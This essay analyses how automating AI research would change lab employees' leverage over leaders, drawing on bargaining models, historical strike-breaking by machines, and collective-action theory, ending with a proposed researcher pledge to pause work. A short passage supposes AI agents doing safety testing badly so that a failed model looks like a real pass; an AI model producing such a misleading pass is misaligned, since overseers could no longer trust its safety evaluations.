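Cutting the staff from nine to one without changing the agents makes the remaining employee's share five times as large, as the scarcity argument predicts. Improving the agents without cutting staff reduces each employee's share by 80%, as the replacement argument predicts. An automating lab does both and moves from the top row to the bottom one. The last employee then has 10%, the same share each of the nine had before, but the staff's combined share has fallen from 90% to 10%.

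Each employee's leverage can grow while the staff's collective leverage shrinks. If a lab that needed all of its 5,000 employees cut them to 50, each of the 50 would have a larger share than before unless the new agents could produce about 99% of the output alone. But the combined share of any staff, however large, stays below 1 − r, where r is the fraction of the output that the agents could produce alone.

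In a dispute over a release, that limit matters more than the shares, because people cannot divide a release as they can money. Suppose the staff together demand a delay that would reduce the leader's output by a share c. The leader gets 1 − c by conceding and r by holding out, so conceding is better only if c is smaller than 1 − r. When r is 0.8, the staff could win a delay that reduces output by 10% but not one that reduces it by 30%, whether there are nine of them or one.

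The example overstates the power of a large staff because it gives every employee a veto, and no lab of 5,000 people needs all of them. Suppose that any five of the nine employees could produce the full output, and that the agents could do nothing alone. Each employee's share would be 5.6%, and all nine together would have 50%. Up to four of them could refuse to work without reducing the output. If the lab dismissed four of the nine, the remaining five would have about 17% each and 83% together. Losing colleagues can therefore strengthen the remaining staff both individually and collectively, provided that the lab has cut only people it could spare and the agents still cannot work without the rest.

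### Why a leader might keep spare people

A leader who understood this might stop short of the smallest possible staff. *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993) models a company that cannot hold its employees to an agreed wage. Until production starts, any employee can reopen negotiations or quit, and the company cannot train a replacement in time. The company and each employee evenly split the gain from working together. When someone quits, the company loses that person's output and must also renegotiate with the others, who may now be harder to do without. If the company needs every employee and none has another job to go to, the model's wage formula gives the same (1 − r)/(n + 1).

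In one of their examples, one worker produces 6, two workers produce 7, and each could earn 2 elsewhere. The second worker adds only 1, so an ordinary employer would hire one person. But a single worker who can renegotiate gets a wage of 4, which leaves the company 2. If the company hires both, each gets 2⅓ and the company keeps 2⅓. The company gains by hiring a second worker who is paid more than they add, because their presence weakens the first worker's bargaining position.

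A lab's leader has a similar reason to keep a second engineer who can run each necessary stage of training. Agents could also provide that backup, perhaps more cheaply. The model also predicts that companies will accept some inefficiency to get technology that produces more with few workers. Suppose a new system in the lab with nine employees halved the full output to 0.5 but let the agents produce 0.4 alone. The leader's share would rise from 0.1 to 0.41. However, Stole and Zwiebel were explaining wages and profits. A leader who is racing competitors needs the output itself, and would probably not halve it to gain bargaining power over staff.

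In their model, forming a union can reduce workers' combined share. If the nine employees with a veto each bargained as a single body, their share would fall from 90% to 50%, because the leader would have one party to satisfy instead of nine. A union raises pay when workers can stand in for each other. Suppose two workers produce 6 together. If either could produce 4 alone, they would get a total of 2⅔ by bargaining separately and 3 as a union. If either could produce only 2 alone, they would get 3⅓ separately and still 3 as a union. *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation* (Horn and Wolinsky, 1988) had found the same pattern for two groups of workers, who organise jointly if they are substitutes and separately if each makes the other more productive.

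This result concerns money. Nine employees who bargain separately for bonuses cost the leader more than one union would, but nine who all want the same model held back gain nothing by making that demand separately. Acting together matters most for them when the lab has more staff than it needs, because a few refusals would then achieve nothing.

Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2018), in *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, later found a mistake in the published version of the model, *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (1996). If a company negotiates with workers one after another, as that version assumed, the first in the queue get more than the last, because a raise for an early worker lowers what later workers can get and so costs the company less than its face value. The Shapley shares remain correct as the outcome that nobody can improve by renegotiating. They also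 result if a worker who rejects the company's offer goes to the back of the queue. This suggests that a leader who settles with objectors one at a time may have to offer the first of them the most.

### How leverage changes over time

The value of r depends partly on how long the staff stay away. Models already in service would keep answering customers for a while, so the leader would lose little on the first day. Cotra guessed that if agents had to do all of a lab's research and engineering, they would get stuck and progress would "grind to a halt within weeks". If so, a two-month strike would stop a lab's research, but a two-day walkout would have little effect.

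A lab with a year's lead could wait out a stoppage of a few weeks, but one whose rival was a month behind could lose its lead. Automation also increases the progress a lab loses in each week of a stoppage. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, which implies that it would now lose as much progress in four weeks as it would once have lost in eight.

That helps staff only with some demands. An ethics board or a limit on military use takes little time to grant, so a faster race gives leaders more reason to fear a strike without making these demands harder to accept. But if staff want a release delayed by two months, a faster race makes both the strike and the delay more harmful to the lab. A leader facing a one-month strike would still lose less time by refusing.

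Agents also raise r as they improve. Cotra describes three milestones. At adequacy, agents can make some progress without people, so r rises above zero. At parity, removing the agents would slow the work more than removing the people. At supremacy, the work would go faster without people, so a walkout would help the leader. She defines full automation as a point between parity and supremacy where the leading company could fire its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed, which means r is above 0.75. She thought adequacy was very close and expected it within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within one more year.

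She added that it would be hard to notice when agents became adequate to do a company's research, because no company would hand its research to agents that could barely do it. A strike would force a lab to try. Until a strike happens, neither the leader nor the staff can be sure of r, so either could start a fight that they would have avoided with better information.

Automation may increase the staff's leverage before reducing it. Gans and Goldfarb modelled work in which the quality of each task multiplies the quality of the others, so one badly done task lowers the value of the whole. When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the rest. Suppose that a researcher splits the day equally between two tasks, and that the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. The output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If an agent does one task at a quality of 0.6, the researcher can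 spend all day on the other, and the output rises to 0.6. Without the researcher it would still be zero, because nobody would do the second task. Once an agent can do that task equally well, the agents alone produce 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, compared with 0.6 if the researcher keeps doing it. A refusal by the researcher would therefore reduce output by 0.25 before automation, by 0.6 when agents can do one task and by 0.24 when they can do both.

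*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds a similar path for wages across a whole economy. Wages rise at first because automation raises productivity, then decline as machines displace workers, and collapse as automation nears completion.

Agents learn from the work of staff, so staff can affect how quickly they reach the downward part of this path. In *Training Your Replacement*, Gans and Landry (2026) considered a worker who can either cooperate with this training or obstruct it while remaining productive. Training will end the job anyway, so dismissal is a weaker threat, and the company has to pay more to keep the worker from slacking. The worker ends up better off than without AI, but this gain disappears if the company can credibly promise a bonus for completing the training.

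Their main example is Meta, which in April 2026 began recording employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train its AI systems. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition asking the company to cancel the programme or make it optional, and by June Meta had scaled it back.

A researcher who withholds knowledge achieves little if colleagues keep sharing theirs. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) models a company that trains an AI system on its employees' knowledge. The system lets the company produce something even when a job stays empty, which lowers what it must pay employees later. Because employees' contributions are partly interchangeable, each person who shares knowledge weakens everyone else's bargaining position. Collective bargaining over the data solves this problem in the model, which assumes that workers have no disagreements with each other.

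Staff could also begin to lose leverage before agents are good enough to replace them. Leduc and Liu (2024) argue in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* that the threat of automation is enough to weaken workers in wage negotiations. A leader who expects adequate agents in six weeks might wait out a strike that would otherwise ruin the lab.

Powerful staff may give employers a reason to automate sooner. Presidente (2020) compared countries and found more investment in industrial robots where institutions favour workers. The link was stronger in industries with large costs that companies cannot recover, where workers can demand more once the money is spent. AI labs resemble those industries because they spend enormous sums on computing. But the finding is a correlation from factories, and the labs would want to automate research even if their staff never objected.

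### Whether staff power is near its peak

In May 2026 Lovely argued that AI workers' power was near its peak. He wrote that researchers are irreplaceable for now, but that they are trying to build systems that can do all of AI research, which would let companies replace their most expensive employees with chips. Some people were predicting this by the end of 2026, but he thought it would take longer. He thought staff had a lot of influence over whether a lab signs a Pentagon contract, but he did not expect them to turn their employers away from automating research, which would end that influence if it succeeded.

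The investor writing for Brookings had predicted the opposite in early 2025, that researchers' power would "only grow over time" along with the power of the technology. This would be true as long as labs could not work without researchers, because a refusal would hold up increasingly valuable work. It stops being true once r rises quickly enough to outweigh that growth in value.

Events since May suggest that the peak had not yet passed. In October, Fried, Mills and Curi (2026) wrote in *AI's rebellion phase* that any deal the labs make with the Trump administration or one another would also have to satisfy the labs' top scientists. This is the judgement of journalists about a small elite, and most employees have no such influence.

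Different groups of staff may also have the most leverage at different times. *AI safety has 12 months left*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that safety researchers might stop being scarce within 12 to 18 months. One reader objected that labs may pay for safety research only to keep their star capabilities researchers happy. If so, safety staff never had leverage of their own, and little would change until AI agents could replace the star researchers. A refusal by those researchers would hurt a leader more than one by safety staff, but the objection probably goes too far, since labs also need safety work to sell reliable products.

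Some of those stars work on automation. In August, Axios relayed a report that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was rejoining OpenAI to work on AI systems that help improve their successors. People in these jobs could do more than most to delay the loss of staff power, but they have chosen to work on the technology that would cause it.

Lovely's prediction could fail if some necessary tasks resist automation for a long time. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages rise forever if enough very difficult tasks remain, and eventually collapse if too few do. A shrinking group of superstars might earn ever-higher pay while most workers' labor loses its value. A small lab staffed by such superstars would fit the scarcity argument. The labs' figures show agents completing longer tasks each month, but they cannot show how many very difficult tasks will be left.

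Physical work will probably take longer to automate than research. Cotra treats AI production, including chip factories and power plants, as a separate field that agents will master later. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she asks how many people a population of AI systems would need for physical tasks, and whether those people would need expertise or could follow the AI's directions. She thought it more likely than not that AI would be able to sustain itself without people within ten years. Until then, somebody could still switch off the power, but that person would seldom be a lab researcher. Many of the workers who could do it aren't employed by the lab and know nothing about a disputed release. If an AI system can guide a newcomer through the job, these workers will be easy to replace too.

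Credentials give a few employees a different kind of veto. Someone has to control access to the computing cluster and to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. An administrator who refused to grant that access could stop AI agents, however capable. But the leader can give a second person the same access beforehand, or order the company to transfer it, so this veto might last only hours or days. It would last longer if the lab's systems required several people to approve each release and the leader could not change that rule alone.

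A legal requirement for sign-off could last longer still. Suppose a law barred a lab from releasing a model until a named safety officer had certified it. Even if agents did all the research and testing, the leader would still need the officer's signature, because the officer's power would come from the law rather than from a rare skill. But the requirement would do little to restrain a leader who could dismiss the officer and appoint someone more willing to sign.

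## When employers used machines to defeat strikes

For two centuries, employers have been finding out how much they can produce without striking workers. Some had machines built to replace them, while others kept going with new equipment, different staff or less output. A lab leader who wanted to use AI agents against a walkout would face many of the same problems.

Strike-breaking by automation means using machines to reduce what workers can win by stopping work. An employer may respond to a strike by having a machine built so that the next strike does less damage. It may also keep a machine ready as a threat, which can work even if the machine is never used. Machines can also let managers continue production during a strike, but only if they are already installed.

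### Machines built to weaken skilled workers

The best-known case comes from the cotton mills around Manchester. A spinning mule drew out and twisted cotton into yarn on hundreds of spindles at once. By the 1820s machinery did much of this work, but a skilled man still had to wind the finished yarn evenly onto the spindles. Parliament legalised unions in 1824, and the spinners soon went on strike. *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution* (Aurich and Dittmar, 2023) recounts how the mill owners hired the engineer Richard Roberts to make a mule that did not need this skill. He patented his self-acting mule in 1825.

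Andrew Ure, a chemist who admired the factory system, praised the machine in a book ten years later. He wrote that it was "destined to restore order among the industrious classes" and that science would always make "the refractory hand of labour" docile. By his account, the machine also worked as a threat, because news of it frightened the spinners' union before any mill had used it.

Marx despised Ure but accepted much of his account. In *Capital Volume One*, he called machinery the most powerful weapon against strikes and ranked the self-acting mule first among the inventions employers had used for this purpose. Ure wanted to discourage strikes and Marx wanted to expose capitalists, so both had reason to exaggerate what the mule achieved. Marx also pointed out that Ure contradicted himself. Ure warned workers that their strikes hastened mechanisation, but a few pages earlier he had written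 that the factory system would have developed faster without them.

Historians still disagree about why Roberts's machine appeared when it did. Kristine Bruland argued in 1982 that industrial conflict was a source of invention, citing the mule and machines for printing calico and combing wool. Economic historians who stress the high price of English labour would expect such machines even without strikes. Aurich and Dittmar find no rise in spinners' wages before the invention, which counts against a simple explanation based on pay. But they also quote an 1836 writer who said that inventors had been working on mechanisation for 24 years, and had worked hardest when manufacturers faced a strike or the threat of one. The 1824 strike probably made this work more urgent.

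The machine spread slowly. Almost ten years after the patent, a little over sixty mills were using it, and only for the coarser yarns. The economist William Lazonick found in 1979 that the minders, the men who ran the new mules, kept much of the spinners' old power. Each minder supervised younger assistants, called piecers, who mended broken threads, and he paid them out of his own earnings. Employers could have put cheaper workers in charge, but the minders saved managers the work of recruiting the piecers and keeping them working. By the end of the century the minders had one of the strongest unions in Britain.

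Lazonick's finding is compatible with harm to spinners. Aurich and Dittmar report that the invention brought in lower-paid jobs and that wages fell for men who still worked the older mules. But Roberts had automated the skilled task and not the supervision around it, so the men who supervised could still stop the mill.

Cyrus McCormick II supposedly went further and accepted a worse product to defeat a union. Skilled moulders at his Chicago harvesting-machine factory shaped the sand moulds for iron parts, and in 1885 they won a strike over pay. McCormick then installed moulding machines that unskilled men could operate, and the union lost its place in the factory. The labour historian Robert Ozanne reconstructed the episode in 1967, and Winner (1980) made it famous in the essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* A Substack summary with the same title says the machines cost half a million dollars,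 and that they worked worse and were more expensive than the moulders. According to Winner, McCormick abandoned them after three years, once the union was gone.

McCormick may have bought a promising technology too early, hoping both to save money and to get rid of the union. The machines' failure does not prove that he expected them to fail. Twenty-five years later, Kennedy (1911) wrote in *Banishing Skill from the Foundry* that moulders' hostility had slowed the spread of moulding machines, but that economic forces had made the machines steadily more profitable. Kennedy sympathised with the moulders and was writing for a socialist magazine, so he had no obvious reason to play down employers' hostility to unions.

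Kennedy also describes how the union adapted. In about 1905 its national convention declared that it did not oppose the machines, and it let their operators join. The moulders had lost at McCormick's factory, but elsewhere their union could hope to organise the people who worked the machines.

The dispute over machine tools is about which technology employers chose to develop. After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to cut metal parts automatically. With record-playback, a machinist made the first part by hand while a tape recorded the tool's movements, and the machine then repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office wrote the movements as numbers. The US Air Force funded the development of numerical control at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and industry eventually adopted it.

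In *Forces of Production*, the historian David Noble argued that managers preferred numerical control, which ran machine tools from a written program, to recording a machinist's movements and playing them back, partly because it took decisions away from machinists, who had strong unions. Critics answer that the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complex curves, which a machinist could not easily cut by hand for a recording, and that correcting a program is simpler than recording a part again. This technical case is strong for aircraft parts and weaker for ordinary ones. Even Noble found that numerical control gave managers less independence than they had hoped for, because machinists still had to watch the cut and correct bad programs, and could choose instead to run a faulty program as written and let it ruin the part.

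### Printing newspapers without the printers

The self-acting mule came too late to help employers through the strike that prompted it. In the Wapping dispute of 1986, the employer had the equipment ready before the strike began.

Rupert Murdoch's company News International published four national newspapers in Britain, including *The Times* and *The Sun*. Its printers had great workplace power, because a newspaper that misses a night's printing cannot sell that issue later. Compositors set the type and retyped what journalists had written. The company secretly fitted out a new plant at Wapping in east London with a computer system that let journalists enter their articles directly. It told the unions the plant was for a new evening paper.

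On 24 January 1986, about 5,500 print workers went on strike after talks over the move to Wapping broke down. News International dismissed them and began producing all four of its papers there. The strikers picketed the plant for just over a year and gave up in February 1987 without getting their jobs back.

The computers eliminated the need for compositors, but they could not run the presses or deliver the papers. Members of the electricians' union did much of the work in the plant. The company sent the papers out by lorry because railway workers might have refused to handle them. It also offered its journalists £2,000 more a year to move, and most accepted. If the journalists and electricians had joined the printers' strike, News International would have had nobody to run its modern plant.

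Murdoch also benefited from secrecy, because the printers did not know that the plant was ready and so overestimated how much damage a strike would do. Lab staff could make the same mistake if their leaders had tested agents on the whole research process and kept the results secret.

### Replacing air traffic controllers with other people

On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike for better pay and a shorter working week. As federal employees they had no legal right to strike. President Reagan gave them 48 hours to return and then dismissed the 11,345 who stayed out.

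The controllers seemed to have as much workplace power as Silver's car workers, since no airliner could fly safely without them. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employed them, had planned for a strike. It staffed the towers and radar centres with about 3,000 supervisors, 2,000 controllers who had not joined the strike and 900 military controllers. It also limited flights. Airlines flew roughly half of their usual schedule at first and soon about 80%.

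In the previous section's terms, r rose from about 0.5 to about 0.8 with hardly any new automation. The FAA did this by using people who already knew the job and giving them less to do. Many of them worked very long hours, which the FAA could not have sustained indefinitely. It expected to rebuild its workforce within two years but took closer to ten, because training a controller is slow and many trainees fail.

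The government defeated the air traffic controllers' strike long before it had machines that could replace the strikers. Within months of the strike, the FAA published a plan to modernise air traffic control with computers that would let each controller handle more aircraft. In 1994, after years of delays and rising costs, it cancelled much of the plan's main project, the Advanced Automation System.

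Few employers could have followed the FAA's example. The agency ran the country's only air traffic control system, so airlines and passengers had to put up with fewer flights. A car maker or a newspaper that cut its output by half would have lost customers to competitors.

### Whether strikes lead to automation

Famous cases are a biased sample, because people remember the strikes that led to important machines and forget those that led to none. To correct for this bias, Aurich and Dittmar collected more than 500 reports of strikes in *The Times* between 1790 and 1849 and compared them with patents in 21 industries, year by year. Each additional report was associated with about 1.8% more patents in the same industry that year.

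The link was strongest in textiles after 1824, when unions were legal. There, an additional report was associated with about 4% more textile patents in the main analysis, although the draft's introduction gives 7.6%. The result hardly changed when Aurich and Dittmar controlled for wages and output. Patents did not rise in the year before strikes, as they might have if workers were reacting to new inventions. Strikes were also associated with more patents of above-average quality, but not with more patents in the top 5% for quality, which suggests that strikes encouraged useful improvements more than breakthroughs.

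Some employers said openly that they had turned to machines because of strikes. When boilermakers went on strike in 1837, the engineer William Fairbairn pleaded with them, then, he later wrote, "determined to do without them" and had a riveting machine made. James Nasmyth, who invented the steam hammer, told a commission that he had responded to strikes in 1851 by introducing self-acting tools. Marx quotes him as saying that he cut his adult workforce from 1,500 to 750 and considerably increased his profits.

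More surprisingly, textile patents after 1824 shifted towards tasks whose workers had not previously formed unions, and shifted further when there were strikes. Inventors were apparently making unorganised workers more useful, rather than only copying what organised workers did. An employer can weaken a strong group of workers by expanding the part of production that does not depend on them.

Patents measure invention, however, and employers can take years to adopt a machine, as they did with the mule. Research on modern industrial robots measures adoption directly, but its results conflict. In *Institutions, Holdup and Automation*, Presidente (2022) studied 53 countries between 1993 and 2013 and found that robots are more common where institutions favour workers. Car makers in Belgium, France, Japan and South Korea used about 100 robots for every thousand employees, while those in Ireland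 used 5. Countries with such institutions also invested less in equipment that needs people to operate it, which suggests that employers invest less in machines that cannot replace workers when those workers have more bargaining power.

Other research suggests that cooperation between employers and workers explains part of this correlation. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020), in *Robots and Worker Voice*, studied more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots. *Conflict or cooperation?*, a study of 25 wealthy countries between 1993 and 2017, found more robots where institutions encourage employers and workers to cooperate. Workers who expect to keep their jobs have less reason to resist a machine, and German works councils seem to provide some of this job security. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor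 Versus Robots?*, found that the councils made existing employees less likely to lose their jobs when a plant adopted robots.

The most direct test is *The robots strike back?* (2026), which compared strikes with the adoption of robots in 14 European countries from 1992 to 2017. It found no conclusive evidence that strikes alone predict automation. Strikes were associated with more automation in countries that leave labour relations largely to the market, and with slower automation in countries with more regulation and cooperation. The United States and Britain are closer to the first group, so staff at frontier labs there have more reason than German car workers to expect an employer to respond to a strike by automating.

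Automation can also weaken unions when no employer intends it to. *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues, 2025) measured union membership by region and industry in 15 Western European countries from 2002 to 2018. Membership fell in the regions most exposed to robots, but there was no clear evidence that it fell within the automated industries. The same economists explain in *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat* (IZA World of Labor) that jobs moved from factories to shops, hotels and personal services, where small workplaces and high staff turnover make organising hard.

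In *Unions and robots*, Balcázar (2022) proposes a different cause for the United States. He argues that robots make skilled workers more productive, so they give up more output when they spend time on union activity. He finds that unions lost members and political influence where industry adopted robots between 2004 and 2014. Either process could happen at a lab. If agents took over research while the company hired mainly salespeople, its workforce would shift towards employees who know less about the models. And a researcher who directs a dozen agents would give up far more work by spending an afternoon organising colleagues than a researcher without agents would.

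New technology has sometimes made workers bolder. *More Power to the People* examines Sweden in the early twentieth century, when labour disputes increased as electricity spread, and the country became one of the most strike-prone in the industrialised world. Electrification destroyed old jobs but also created good ones, and workers in demand can strike for more. AI researchers might similarly gain leverage for a time before they lose it.

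### How well the comparison fits AI labs

Richard Roberts, an engineer from outside the mills, built the self-acting mule, so the spinners had no chance to refuse to build it. At the labs, the people whom agents may replace also design the agents, and they could refuse to work on automated research while they are still needed for it.

That power may be of limited use. Many staff would have to act together to stop the work, and they would have to do so before any particular quarrel with their leaders had begun. If they refused, the lab might still be able to use a competitor's agents, much as mill owners turned to an outside engineer. According to Aurich and Dittmar, the share of textile patents taken out by independent machine makers rose sharply after 1824, so employers were not limited to inventors on their own payroll.

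On the other hand, a strike at a lab would probably speed up automation less than a strike in a cotton mill did. Mill owners needed a reason to pay for an uncertain invention, and the spinners' strikes gave them one. Labs don't need a strike to give them a reason to automate, but a walkout could still affect which tasks they automate first. If the people who evaluate models for dangerous abilities kept refusing, a leader would have a new reason to train agents to do evaluations.

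A bigger difference is that agents can be copied. Each self-acting mule had to be manufactured, delivered and installed, so the spinners Lazonick describes had years to adjust and make themselves useful as minders. Once an agent can do a job, a lab can start as many copies as its chips allow on the same day. That makes agents more useful to a leader than the mule was, both as a threat and during a strike. It also removes most of the time that staff would have to adjust.

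The agents would still need people to direct them, which would give staff some leverage. In the older cases, the mule still needed minders, numerical control needed machinists, and the Wapping computers needed journalists and electricians. The FAA's supervisors could take over because they had once been controllers, and a lab's leader might similarly turn to managers, many of whom were once researchers. But research methods change quickly, and a manager who last ran an experiment three years ago may not notice when an agent has gone wrong.

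The leader could also copy the FAA by cutting back. If half the research staff walked out, the leader could suspend the lab's less important projects and put everyone who stayed on training the next model. The lab's customers, unlike air passengers, could go elsewhere, but they might not notice for some months that it had stopped its long-term research.

US law might slow a leader who tried to make the replacement permanent. In *Automation as Retaliation*, Gantt, a Harvard law student, explains that an American employer may permanently replace people who strike for economic reasons with other people, but that the law is unclear on whether it may permanently automate their jobs. He proposes that employers should have to prove a legitimate business reason for automating the jobs. He accepts that a company might do so by showing that it had already automated much of its work before the strike,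 an argument the leading labs could easily make.

In disputes about safety, replacing staff with machines may carry a particular danger, which is that nobody notices when the machines do the work badly. McCormick, if the story is true, put up with bad castings to get rid of the moulders, but anyone in the factory could see a bad casting. If a lab's safety testers refused to approve a model and the leader gave the testing to agents that did it badly, the result might look the same as a real pass.

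## Whether a small staff coordinates more easily

Lab employees who want to stop a release usually have no union to call a strike, so they have to find out who agrees, settle on a demand and trust each other to stick to it. Ten people should manage this more easily than a thousand, as a famous theory predicts, but a leader can also deal with ten people more easily.

### Olson's argument and the objections to it

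A collective action problem arises when everyone in a group would gain from a joint effort, but each person would gain even more by leaving the effort to others. If a walkout delays a dangerous model, the colleagues who kept working are as safe as those who walked out, and they still have their pay. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that self-interested people in a large group will therefore not act for their common good, even if they all agree on what it is, unless somebody forces them or offers a separate reward for taking part.

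Suppose each employee would give up a year's pay to stop a release, joining a walkout costs a month's pay, and the chance of success equals the share of the staff who join. At a lab of ten, each person who joins adds ten percentage points to that chance, which is worth 1.2 months' pay to them, slightly more than joining costs. At a lab of 1,000, each person adds a tenth of a percentage point, worth less than half a day's pay, so nobody who compared the two amounts would join.

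Olson expected small groups to serve their common interests better than large ones, but still to do less than would be best for them. Members with the most at stake tend to carry more than their share of the burden, which he called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. At a small lab, colleagues might leave all the objecting to one famous researcher who could easily find another job.

Olson's theory fits disputes over pay better than disputes over conscience. He acknowledged that altruists might act together, but he thought this rarely mattered in practice, and he considered his theory of little use for studying religious and philanthropic organisations. An engineer who resigns alone over a military contract is probably not making the self-interested calculation Olson describes. Group size also matters less when members do not have to divide what they win. Each person's share of a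 fixed bonus pool shrinks as the group grows, but a cancelled release protects each employee just as well in a large group as in a small one.

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell objected that larger groups have more resources and more people who might contribute. If one employee in 20 would refuse whatever the consequences, a lab of 500 has about 25 such people, while a lab of ten probably has one or none. The 25 could organise a protest, though they could stop the work only if the other 475 couldn't take it over.

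### Who goes first

Many people will join a protest only after others have. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number of others they need to see acting before the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

In Mark Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people are in a place where a riot might start. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and soon all 100 are rioting. If somebody with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins in. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A leader who sees one employee protesting therefore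 cannot conclude that the others are content.

With ten employees and thresholds from 0 to 9, the same replacement also leaves one protester. A small staff is just as vulnerable to a gap near the start but has fewer places where a gap can occur. If everyone after the first person had a 1% chance of needing one more colleague than expected, all ten employees would join 91% of the time, compared with 37% for a staff of 100.

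A staff of ten can also restart a stalled protest more easily than a staff of 100. After the replacement, two employees each need two others to act first. If they talk, they can agree to join together. Each then has two companions, the first protester and the other employee, and the remaining seven follow. In a staff of 100, the two might never find each other. Some people also care about the share of colleagues who have joined rather than the number. Someone waiting for 2% of the staff would not join a lone protester in a staff of 100, but would at a lab of ten, where one protester is 10% of the staff.

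On the other hand, a small staff may include nobody willing to start a protest. If one person in 50 would protest alone, a lab of ten has an 18% chance of employing at least one such person, and a lab of 100 has an 87% chance.

Real employees are less predictable than the people in the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) confirmed that small differences in who belongs to a group can start or stop a chain reaction, but also found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to those differences. Somebody who usually waits for two colleagues to join may one day join after one, and that is enough to restart the chain.

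### Holding out together

Once a protest has begun, the protesters have to resist threats and offers. If each person stands firm with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that everyone does so is about 35% in a group of ten and about 1 in 38,000 in a group of 100.

That calculation applies when the leader needs only one person to give in, as might happen if AI agents let any single employee run the whole project. If each of the ten did something that neither colleagues nor agents could do, any one of them could stop the work by continuing to refuse, and at least one almost certainly would. Automation can therefore raise the number of people who must keep refusing from one to the whole staff.

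Most disputes fall between these cases. The table shows what happens if a protest succeeds when at least 80% of the staff hold out.

| Share of staff needed | Chance that each person holds out | Staff of 10 succeeds | Staff of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 80% | 0.9 | 93% | 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.7 | 38% | 2% |

If a protest can succeed without everyone joining, a larger staff can be more reliable than a small one. In a group of 100, people who are firmer than expected mostly offset those who are less firm, so the protest nearly always succeeds if people are on average firmer than it requires and nearly always fails if they are not. In a group of ten, two or three people can change the result either way.

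People's decisions are also correlated. Suppose that half the time something strengthens everyone's resolve and each person holds out with a probability of 0.99, while the other half of the time the probability is 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but the chance that all ten hold out rises to 51%, and for all 100 it rises from almost nothing to 18%. Microsoft's job offer helped the 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff spread within a day because it made leaving safer for everyone at once. A leader can also weaken everyone's resolve, for example by offering the whole staff a bonus to stay.

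### How a leader can use small numbers

A leader with ten employees can negotiate with each of them privately. One may want more computing power for a favourite project, another may need the company to sponsor a visa, and a third may only need reassurance. Making thousands of such bargains is impractical, and word of them would spread. Everybody in a team of ten also knows who the organisers are, while the DeepMind employees organising a union in London have tried to avoid giving management an obvious person to win over or punish. According to Steinhorn, they took some inspiration from a "faceless" Serbian student movement that had no single leader.

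A lab that shrinks can also choose who stays. Suppose 200 of 1,000 employees would refuse a dangerous order. A leader who can identify them, and who plans to keep only ten people, can pick all ten from the other 800. Some organisers think technology companies already select staff this way. JS Tan, co-author of a book on technology workers, told Blanc (*How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?*, 2026) that since about 2022 employers have aimed layoffs at AI ethics, diversity and content moderation teams to shift the balance of power. Companies were also cutting costs then, so the layoffs alone do not prove this motive.

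Leaders can divide the work so that no employee sees enough of it to object. For example, one person might prepare data and another run tests, while agents combine the results. Dividing work this way is harder in a small lab if each employee has a broad job, but it becomes easier as agents take over communication between teams.

Small groups also have less privacy. Many of the Google employees who opposed classified work withheld their names, which would be pointless in a group of ten. A manager could read every message ten people send on company systems. AI agents could do the same for 10,000 people, so large groups may lose their privacy too.

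### Evidence from workplaces

Studies of unions and strikes do not show that small workforces organise more easily. In Britain and the United States, union membership has long been more common in large workplaces than in small ones, and large plants have more strikes. Agnolin and colleagues likewise thought small workplaces were one reason unions struggled in shops and hotels.

These patterns only weakly support Oliver and Marwell. A union gets more members for the same effort in a large plant, so it has reason to recruit there first. A plant of 1,000 people also has a hundred times as many workers who could start a dispute as a workshop of ten. And workers in a small firm may settle a grievance by talking to the owner, so it never appears in strike counts.

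The labs' own petitions show a different pattern. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter* counted 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI on the February 2026 letter about military AI. Roughly 2% of OpenAI's 4,500 or so employees had signed, compared with less than 1% at Google, even measured against Google's smaller 2018 workforce. The smaller company had the higher share, but a far larger proportion of its employees work on AI. Both companies are also much larger than a lab of ten, so the comparison is weak evidence about a lab that size.

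### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise that binds only once enough other people have made it, so nobody has to go first. In the group of ten whose thresholds have a gap near the start, all ten could sign a pledge that takes effect at ten signatures, because everyone's threshold would then be met at once.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, proposes such a pledge for lab researchers. If at least N employees at each frontier lab signed, the signers would all stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months. They could take holiday or unpaid leave, or come to work and refuse everything except safety projects. The proposal does not set N or K, and suggests first surveying researchers on what they would accept. It names seven companies, including xAI and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek.

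Signatories would give their real names and prove where they work, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. Before then, a website would show only the number of signatures at each company, without naming the companies. According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address, and foreign researchers on some US visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.

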